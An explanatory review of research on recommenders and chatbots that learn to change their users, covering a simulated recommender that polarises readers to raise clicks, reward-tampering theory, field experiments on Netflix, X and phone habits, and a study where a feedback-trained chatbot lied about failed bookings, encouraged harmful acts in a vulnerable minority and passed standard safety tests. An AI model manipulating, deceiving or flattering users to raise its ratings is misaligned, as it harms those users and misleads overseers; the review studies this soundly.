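To see whether a standard algorithm would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns 1 for each click. The five types of user differ in how likely they are to click on an article from each source:

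| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule about polarisation. Each right-wing article that a left-wing user sees multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The same rule applies to right-wing users with the sides reversed, and centrists don't change. They based the rule on research suggesting that heavy exposure to the other side's content can make social media users more partisan, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

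The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and favours the action with the highest estimate. The experiment used the simple form of the method rather than the "deep" form, which uses a neural network, because the simple form provably converges towards the best policy. A deep version might have settled on a harmless policy even if a tampering one earned more reward. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click at the end counted almost as much as a click at the start. The recommender could observe only how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on.

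Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users clicked on only one in ten of them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked.

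The middle phase is hard to explain except as tampering. By then the recommender had profiled the user, and she rarely clicked on right-wing articles, so showing them was useful only for its effect on her later behaviour. The centrist exception supports this reading, because the opposing articles disappeared for the one type of user they did not affect. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were absent from training, such as an extreme left-winger who clicked on half of left-wing articles and one in twenty of the others.

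The researchers compared the trained recommender with two simpler ones. One chose sources at random throughout. The other chose at random for the first ten articles, then always picked the source with the best click rate so far. This resembles a bandit algorithm, which learns which option gives the most reward without considering how its choices might change the options. The trained recommender's rewards were similar to those of the bandit-like one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy, even though a policy that wasn't designed to tamper did about as well.

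But the bandit-like recommender also polarised people. Ten random choices include three or four articles from the opposing side on average. Suppose each of these multiplies the click probability by 1.2. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing articles clicks on 30 × 0.4 = 12. If she sees four right-wing articles first, her probability of clicking on a left-wing article rises from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75, and the expected total is 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9. The bandit-like recommender would get up to about 16 clicks, which is more than 12 only because it accidentally polarises her. So we can't conclude from the similar rewards that the trained recommender could have done as well without changing its users' politics.

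The simulation is no evidence that real people respond this way, because the polarising effect was built in. It does show that an ordinary algorithm can find such an effect from clicks alone, if one exists, and can learn which users it works on. A real platform has millions of items, and its users' interests also change for other reasons, so any effect would be much harder to find.

### When the user's own verdict changes

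In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the reward function never changes. That is true of the software, but the designers care about clicks and ratings because they are supposed to express the user's judgment, which does change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) include this change in a framework they call the dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

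An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, *R*. The dynamic version has a family of them, *R*_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ the user might be in. A cognitive state includes the user's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the system does. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change both. The user can score the same action high in one cognitive state and low in another, so someone has to decide which score to use.

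Recommenders that learn from clicks as they arrive have in effect settled this already, because each action gets the score that the user gives it at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the real-time reward. Over a horizon of *H* steps it is

*U* = *R*_θ₀(step 0) + *R*_θ₁(step 1) + … + *R*_θ₍*H*−1₎(step *H* − 1)

where θ₀ is the user's cognitive state at the first step, θ₁ her state at the second, and so on. This is one of eight candidate objectives that they compare.

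Their main example concerns a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob as he is now scores the conspiracy content at −100. Once converted, he scores it at +100. For the scores that he gives to inaction, the paper has a second example, about an AI personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. With those figures, the scores are:

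| Bob's state | System shows conspiracies | System does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Converted | +100 | −100 |

If the system always shows him conspiracies, it gets −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one. If it never does, it gets +10 at every step.

| Horizon (steps) | Always show | Never show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
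| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Converting Bob pays from the third step onward. (Two tables in the paper's appendix put the change earlier, but the main text and these scores agree on the third step.)

Natural Bob would want the system never to show him this content, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob would want it always to do so, even if he later stopped being one. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. In the personal trainer example, Diana is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and disapprove of influencing Bob, although the numbers in the two examples are the same. An incentive to change someone is therefore not enough to show that the change would be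 bad.

One objection is that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored it at −10,000, so that a short campaign to convert him wouldn't increase the total reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could raise his own scores in the same way, and natural Bob could respond by lowering his again, indefinitely. Adding up real-time rewards assumes that 100 points from one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense.

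### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Over *H* steps, converting Bob earns 100*H* − 200 and leaving him alone earns 10*H*. The difference is

90*H* − 200

The loss of 200 happens once, while the gain of 90 recurs at every step. If Bob hated the first exposure a hundred times as much, the gains from converting him would take longer to exceed the loss, but they eventually would.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. It covers settings that have finitely many states, no randomness and only two cognitive states: the user's original one, θ_A, and a changed one, θ_B. She moves to θ_B only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a state it can reach, and she never moves back. Write *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) for the average reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation *s* and cognitive state θ. Let *s*₀ be the starting situation and *s*_B the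 situation just after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

*r̄*(π, *s*_B, θ_B) − max *r̄*(π′, *s*₀, θ_A) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the user. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

Put in words, if a changed user would give better scores on average than the system could ever get from her as she is, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing her. The proof works because reaching the influencing action takes a limited number of steps and can cost only a limited amount of reward. After that the advantage keeps growing with the horizon, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cost. (Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, since leaving him alone restores his old views. It would fit if his conversion were permanent.)

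The theorem's condition requires the higher scores to last, so it can fail if lowered expectations rise again or the user adapts to the change. It does not depend on how strongly the original user would object to the change.

Many systems use a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, with much the same effect. If the interaction goes on forever and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the system does better by converting Bob when 200γ − 100 > 10, or γ > 0.55. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation used a discount factor of 0.999.

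### Short horizons and clickbait

Shortening a system's horizon can remove the incentive to change users, but it can also lead the system to influence them in other ways. A system that considers only the next step will leave Bob alone, because it compares −100 with +10. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show how a short horizon can produce influence. Misleading headlines get a better response today but leave the reader disillusioned, so she responds less well to everything afterwards.

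Suppose a trusting reader scores clickbait at 3 and real news at 2, but a single piece of clickbait permanently lowers her scores to 0 for clickbait and 1 for real news by disillusioning her. A system that plans only one step ahead shows her clickbait first, then real news, for a ten-step total of 3 + 9 × 1 = 12. Showing only real news would have earned it 20.

A system that plans two steps ahead does better. News followed by clickbait is worth 2 + 3 = 5, and clickbait followed by news is worth 3 + 1 = 4, so it starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan after every article, it will choose news each time and never show the clickbait it planned. If the interaction ends after two steps, it will show clickbait at the second step, because no later reward depends on that choice.

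The one-step system has no incentive to disillusion its reader in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because her future trust has no effect on the only reward the system considers. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition. On theirs, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user's cognitive state develop differently from how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects, so it covers the reader's disillusionment, because the system's best policy causes it even though the system gains nothing from it.

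According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They describe a hypothetical recommender for which a longer horizon removes the incentive to show clickbait but also gives the system enough time to learn how to get its users addicted. Habits take weeks or months to form, so a system that optimizes only for the next day has no incentive to build them for the sake of later visits.

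A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to recover the reward lost in the process. It also lets the system account for harm that lowers its reward later. Lengthening the horizon can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to influence users, and the effect can change direction more than once. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system that influences the user loses 10 points at each of the first two steps. It then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on past zero into losses, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested this system at 5 steps and at 20 would find no problem.

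### Systems that are less short-sighted than they look

A short horizon helps only if the system really has one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that changing how a system learns can lengthen its effective horizon without changing its reward. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

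In one of two very simple tests, the system has to predict two random numbers, and its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. A system that optimizes only for the current round should still guess zero for both.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the system plays each round against its own previous choice. Defecting raises its reward in the current round but lowers it in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which gives future rewards no weight, so the system should always defect. If it learns to cooperate, it is responding to future rewards that its designers meant it to ignore.

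Ordinary learning algorithms mostly behaved as intended, though Q-learning sometimes failed. Failures also became common when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, then makes small random changes to the settings that control how they learn. A copy that happened to make its own future easier will be doing better by the next comparison, so it is kept and copied. The selection process therefore responds to long-term effects, even though each copy learns only from immediate reward.

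Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The mix of users also changed more for the same level of performance. As in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the researchers had programmed the users to respond to what they see. The experiment shows that the training method increased the drift, but not how much drift a real service would cause.

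They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy to a different environment at every step, so that it isn't there to benefit from changes it caused earlier. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Something similar could happen in an ordinary company. Suppose engineers train several versions of a recommender to predict the next click, compare them by how many users return over the following month, and keep the best. The engineers are then selecting for effects over a month, even though they trained each version only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, and a few rounds of selection by people would presumably have a weaker effect than thousands of automated ones. Still, a company can't conclude that its system is short-sighted just because the reward covers only one step.

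### Incentive, capability and intent

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the system engages in the behaviour.

For example, an incentive to drive away unpredictable users exists whenever some users are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden if the algorithm never detects how its choices affect who comes back. Even if the algorithm does detect this, it may not act on the incentive, because working out which articles will make which people leave may be too difficult, or because it can gain more by changing the interests of those who stay.

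The incentive to change users depends on the target and on how people respond. The system's abilities and training affect whether it can act on that incentive. If a company keeps the same target but switches to a more capable recommender, the incentive is just as strong and the new system is better able to act on it. So a finding that today's recommender doesn't change its users' preferences is weak evidence that its successor won't.

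Intent is a separate matter. The designers may not intend any manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that manipulate people although nobody designed them to. It is also unclear whether the systems themselves have intentions. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender showed left-wing users right-wing articles because of the effect on later clicks, which looks like using a means to an end, but it had only counts of articles and clicks and estimates of future reward. The one-step clickbait system has even less, since it doesn't take the reader's later trust into account.

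Whether a system has an incentive to change a reader or changes her as a side effect matters to whoever has to fix it, though a disillusioned reader may not care. Cutting the path from the user's preferences to the reward removes the incentive to change her but doesn't prevent side effects. Designers could also reward the system for keeping her preferences as they are, but then it would have an incentive to stop her from changing her mind for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues often prefer only to remove the incentive, because people should remain free to respond to good arguments and evidence.

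## Do real recommenders change what people want?

Simulated recommenders learned to polarise their users because researchers had programmed the users to polarise. With real people, that part needs evidence. There are three claims to test, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- Recommendations change what people choose. An experimenter can test this by changing the recommendations and recording what people pick.
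- Recommendations change people's preferences or habits, so that they go on choosing differently afterwards. This takes a later measurement, under conditions that are the same for everyone.
- A deployed system has learned to cause such changes because they raise its reward. This takes evidence about the system's training as well as about its users.

### Recommendations change choices

Netflix personalises the grid of titles on each subscriber's home page. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much viewing depends on this personalisation. (All but one worked for Netflix, and the other was a paid contractor.) They randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million people each. For five weeks they showed each group more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of some titles from outside it.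 They then measured where the demoted titles' lost viewing went. If the demoted titles lose 100 plays and one promoted title gains 10 of them, the "diversion ratio" to that title is 0.1.

The researchers used the experiment to check a statistical model of choice, which they fitted to five weeks of viewing by about 2 million American users in early 2025. In the model, each user has some level of interest in each title, and a recommendation adds a bonus to that level. The model's diversion ratios correlated at 0.86 with those from the experiment.

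The researchers used the model to predict how engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would change if Netflix recommended titles in other ways. Random recommendations would reduce it by 16%, showing everyone the most popular titles by 12%, and a basic version of the method Netflix used ten years earlier by 4%. No group in the experiment received these alternatives, so the percentages depend on the model's accuracy.

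Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that she watches it, but Netflix targets its recommendations at particular users. Zielnicki and colleagues compared viewing among people who got a recommendation with viewing among average users who didn't. About 51% of the difference came from the recipients' existing interest in the title, 42% from their stronger response to the recommendation, and only 7% from the boost that a recommendation would give anybody. The system seems to find people who are already inclined to watch a title much more than it creates that inclination.

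The study can't show whether anyone's tastes changed. Its model lets a user's interests depend on her viewing history, so someone who has just watched a sports film may be more likely to pick a sports series next. The film may have given her a taste for sport, or she may already have had one. Zielnicki and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations, because they only needed to predict her next choice.

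### Ratings move towards the prediction

Some recommenders also tell people how much they will probably like something. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether these predictions influence the ratings people give.

In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers showed some of them a made-up prediction from a recommender that they would rate it 1.5, and others a made-up prediction of 4.5. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, those given the high one rated the show 3.48 on average and those given the low one rated it 2.78, a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. A control group that saw no prediction rated it 3.22.

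The effect was about the same when the number appeared after the episode, with averages of 3.43 and 2.88. Seeing it then can't have changed how much anyone enjoyed watching the show. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people while they are working out their answer. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, so people seem to treat the prediction as evidence about the show if they trust its source.

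The other two experiments used a real recommendation algorithm and altered its predictions. In one, 197 people rated television shows, and raising or lowering the predictions by 1.5 points produced a gap of 0.53 standard deviations between the two groups. In the other, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each point the prediction was altered. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that the effect was linear over the range tested.

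Despite that title, the experiments are better evidence of changed ratings than of changed preferences. Participants rated what they saw straight after watching, and the researchers did not return a week later to ask whether they wanted to see another episode. For a company that trains on ratings, though, changed ratings are a problem even if preferences stay the same. Displaying inflated predictions would raise the score, and unintentional errors would look smaller than they are. If a system predicts one point too high and the user's rating moves 0.35 points towards the prediction, the error appears to be only 0.65 points.

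### Habits that outlast a payment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, did measure what happened later. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their smartphone use. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks.

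| Period | Reduction compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Three weeks with payment | 56 minutes a day |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes a day |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day |

After the payments stopped, about a third of the reduction lasted for the next three weeks and about a fifth for the three after that. Someone who had cut down only for the money should have gone straight back to her old level. Economists use the term habit formation when using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. In this experiment, using less reduced later demand.

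People can be glad to have a habit, so Allcott and colleagues also tested for self-control problems. They gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which users mostly could not override on the spot. Using it was optional, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three more weeks with the tool, which is hard to explain unless they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to without it.

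The economists then used these results in a model to estimate that removing self-control problems would directly reduce use by 22 minutes a day, and that weaker habits would eventually bring the reduction to 48 minutes, or 31% of use. This is an estimate of the size of the gap between use and reflective preference that Kleinberg and colleagues had described in theory. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

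A satisfaction survey might miss most of this. The people paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a well-being index, mainly because they could concentrate better, but their happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly.

The experiment has two main weaknesses as evidence about recommenders. First, it tested whole apps, including web browsers, which have no feed, so it can't show how much of the habit comes from the algorithm and how much from other things, such as messages from friends. Second, the participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, though giving more weight to underrepresented groups increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

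### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of a feed algorithm. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

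This amounts to two experiments. One switched the algorithm on for some of the people who had not been using it, and the other switched it off for some of those who had. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
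| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Rejecting investigations of Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All these attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every measure in the table except the last, while switching it off had no significant effects. People who gained the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. The estimates are imprecise because only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed. For the combined measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21.

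The experiment suggests that the effects didn't reverse when the algorithmic feed was switched off, but no participant gained the algorithm for seven weeks and then lost it. The people who lost it had already been using it, and they may differ from those who had actively chosen a chronological feed. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference between the two experiments, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that personality might explain some of it.

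Their preferred explanation is that people started following new accounts. Of the participants who moved to the algorithm, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithm also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. They would have kept seeing those posts if they had switched back, because by then they had chosen to follow the accounts.

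This could also explain an earlier finding. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The algorithm may still have influenced their attitudes earlier, because the study shows only that removing it doesn't quickly undo any effect it had.

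The experiment on X mostly changed users' opinions. Policy priorities come closest to preferences, since they concern what people want a government to deal with. The experiment is also a small example of a score rising while lives stay the same, because turning on the algorithm raised engagement without significantly changing reported well-being.

### What short experiments can rule out

Other experiments have not detected changes in attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube. The researchers altered the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics blame for polarisation. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes.

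This is good evidence against the popular story that a run of partisan videos can radicalise an ordinary viewer in one sitting, because an experiment of this size should have detected such an effect. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), also acknowledges that academic experiments can feasibly detect only effects above a certain size.

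A rule of thumb shows how much this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each. The effect on X was 0.12 standard deviations after about 50 days. If it built up evenly, each day contributed around 0.0025, and an experiment lasting one day would need more than 2.5 million people per group to detect it. (It may not have built up evenly, since following a new account takes a second and affects every later feed.)

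Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If recommendations moved 1% of viewers by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would shift by 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 160,000 people per group to detect that. Short experiments also can't detect new habits, because habits form too slowly.

Longer experiments are therefore more useful here than bigger ones, but what the feed shows matters too. Gauthier and colleagues cite a separate study that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X. This changed how users felt about the other political side, which seven weeks of X's own algorithm had not done.

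### A feed that stayed changed

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week, the platform slightly boosted these clips in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips appeared in her feed.

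In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, night-time use was still 3.6% higher. The effect on total use lasted about six weeks. These averages include everyone in the group, although only 18% received a clip, and the boost affected at most one in about 400 of a typical user's videos that day.

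Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. Suppose, for example, that the system has shown a user five celebrity clips and she watched one, so it estimates that she watches 20% of them. Its estimate for gaming clips is 30%, so it shows her those instead. She would actually watch half of all celebrity clips, but the system can't correct its estimate because it has stopped showing them to her. Then the campaign puts one in her feed and she watches it. Her record is now two out of six, or 33%, and celebrity clips outrank gaming clips from then on.

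The user in this example wants the same things throughout, and only the system's estimate of what she wants changes. The system ranks clips by her predicted response and updates its estimates when she responds. It doesn't need to plan ahead or predict what she might want next month. This feedback can keep engagement high for weeks without an incentive to change anyone.

The best evidence for this account is that recommendations shifted afterwards towards categories that tended to go with an interest in celebrities, such as games and anime, and away from categories such as books and cars. Use of live streams, which the video recommender doesn't control, did not change. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the platform, live-stream use should have risen too.

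The evidence is not conclusive, and Luo and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that the users changed. People became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the system matched them better or that they became more willing to watch. The researchers also report that the share of celebrity clips rose most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences by prior exposure were not statistically significant.

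Habit could also explain part of the result. Someone who stays up late for a week may go on doing so, and if people prefer games and anime at night, their feeds would shift towards both. The effect also faded much like the one in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. About a quarter of the increase in night-time use remained after eight weeks, compared with about a fifth of the reduction in phone use four to six weeks after the payments stopped. We can't tell from the fading alone whether the system had learned something or the users had picked up a habit.

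### When a feedback loop amplifies preferences

A user's interests and her feed can also reinforce each other. She sees more of a topic, becomes more interested in it, and so gets still more of it. Whether this effect keeps growing or dies out depends on two quantities. Let *a* be how much her interest rises when the topic's share of her feed rises by one point, and let *b* be how much that share rises in the next round when her interest rises by one point. A one-off increase of one point in the share then leads to an increase of *ab* points in the next round, (*ab*)² in the round after, and so on.

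| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 19.5 |

The user is equally impressionable in both rows. The results differ because the recommender responds to her more strongly in one than in the other. A feed that shows only the highest-scoring items can have a large *b*, because a slight lead in interest may give a topic most of the places. The growth must stop eventually, since a topic can't fill more than the whole feed.

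When *ab* is less than 1, the increases over all rounds total 1/(1 − *ab*) times the first increase. The loop then magnifies a change for a while but can't sustain it. The sleep campaign fits that pattern, since its effect shrank from week to week. However, the study didn't measure *a* and *b* separately, and on Luo and colleagues' account, *a* could be zero.

A change can also last without amplification if the loop creates something that persists. On X, for example, a followed account stays followed until the user unfollows it. For an ordinary user, this may be a more realistic source of lasting influence than a runaway loop.

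### Has any deployed system learned to do this?

None of these experiments shows that a recommender learned to change its users because changing them increased its reward. Some of the results could come from such a system, but they could equally come from one that optimizes only for the next click.

On X, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that optimizes only for the next reaction would promote popular posts. If many of them came from conservative activists, some users would follow those activists and shift their views. To show that the system had learned to influence people, researchers would need evidence that it promoted the activists partly because of how users would behave after following them.

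A recommender is most likely to change what people want if it is trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon. But YouTube's work on longer horizons, which Carroll and colleagues mention, shows at most that its system had an incentive to influence users.

Outsiders usually can't check any of this. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, and they warn that a platform can change its algorithm mid-study without researchers knowing. Even Luo and colleagues, who had detailed logs from the Chinese platform, never learned how much it boosted the sleep clips.

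According to Allcott and colleagues, a March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The decision concerns what people at the companies chose to build. People can design an addictive app without any learning system, so the decision doesn't show whether recommenders change what people want.

A platform could test whether its own recommender changes what people want. It would train two versions on the same data, one rewarded for the next response and the other for total responses over several months, and randomly assign users to them. Before and after, it would offer everyone the same neutral menu of items and record what they picked. It would then show both groups an identical feed for some weeks and offer the menu again. If the groups still chose differently, the two versions would have had different, lasting effects on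 their preferences or habits.

That would establish a lasting effect but not the reason for it. To find the reason, researchers would need the system's own records of how much immediate and later reward it predicted from each recommendation. A recommendation would be suspicious if the system made it despite predicting a poor immediate response, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. But a system might also show such items to find out what the user likes, so the records alone wouldn't be enough.

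A third version of the recommender could help separate these explanations. Engineers would base its later rewards on similar users who had never seen its earlier recommendations, so changing a user would not increase its reward. It could still learn a user's tastes from her immediate responses. If the suspicious recommendations disappeared in this version, that would be strong evidence that the original made them because of their influence on users. The match between users would never be perfect, and a platform would need a large test to detect subtle effects.

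The company would also have to disclose how it chose between earlier versions of its recommender, because that choice can select for influence over users even when the training doesn't.

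## Do chatbots trained on user approval change their users?

A recommender chooses among items that other people have made, but a chatbot writes each reply for the person who will rate it. It can flatter her, agree with her or talk her into something. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that companies have good reasons to train on her ratings, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free, suit a company's commercial interests and let a chatbot adapt to each user. They tested what such training could do, using simulated users because the same experiment on real people would have been very costly and possibly unethical.

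### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the chatbot to imitate those with especially good ratings and avoid those with especially bad ones. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour.

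| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Why its ratings rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Encourage users who already wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Users heard what they wanted to hear |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with users' views, however extreme | Users heard what they wanted to hear |
| Booking a trip | Say that a failed booking had succeeded | Users couldn't see the error |
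| Advice on a risky step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step | Users who took it had a good experience and rated the later conversation higher |

Only the last row clearly shows the system earning a higher reward by changing the user. Those users began unsure about, for example, whether to try smoking, and the chatbot swayed them. In the booking setting, the chatbot deceived the rater, but she still wanted the ticket. In the therapy and political settings, users rated a single reply straight away, so the training could not reward any lasting change in them. The chatbot gained by agreeing with what they already wanted or believed. Such encouragement might well change a real person, but only as a side effect, as with the clickbait that disillusions its reader.

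The setting in which the user changes is also the least realistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because they programmed the harmful step to turn out pleasantly for the people who took it. Kasirzadeh and Evans also supplied the human response in their simulation.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which most users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while advising everyone else appropriately.

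The majority who preferred sound advice didn't protect the vulnerable minority, because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart and reply to them differently. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice, 2% prefer encouragement, and each user rates the kind of reply she likes 1 and the other kind 0. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98, giving everyone encouragement averages 0.02, and giving each user the kind she likes averages 1. In the main version of the experiment, background notes hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared without that hint, so other differences between the groups were enough for the chatbot to distinguish them.

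Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much, didn't detect the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training.

Two safeguards were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, training with this safeguard led the chatbot to stop lying about failed bookings and instead try to change what users wanted, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

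Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a few real people give ratings like those of the simulated users. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about the answers to factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

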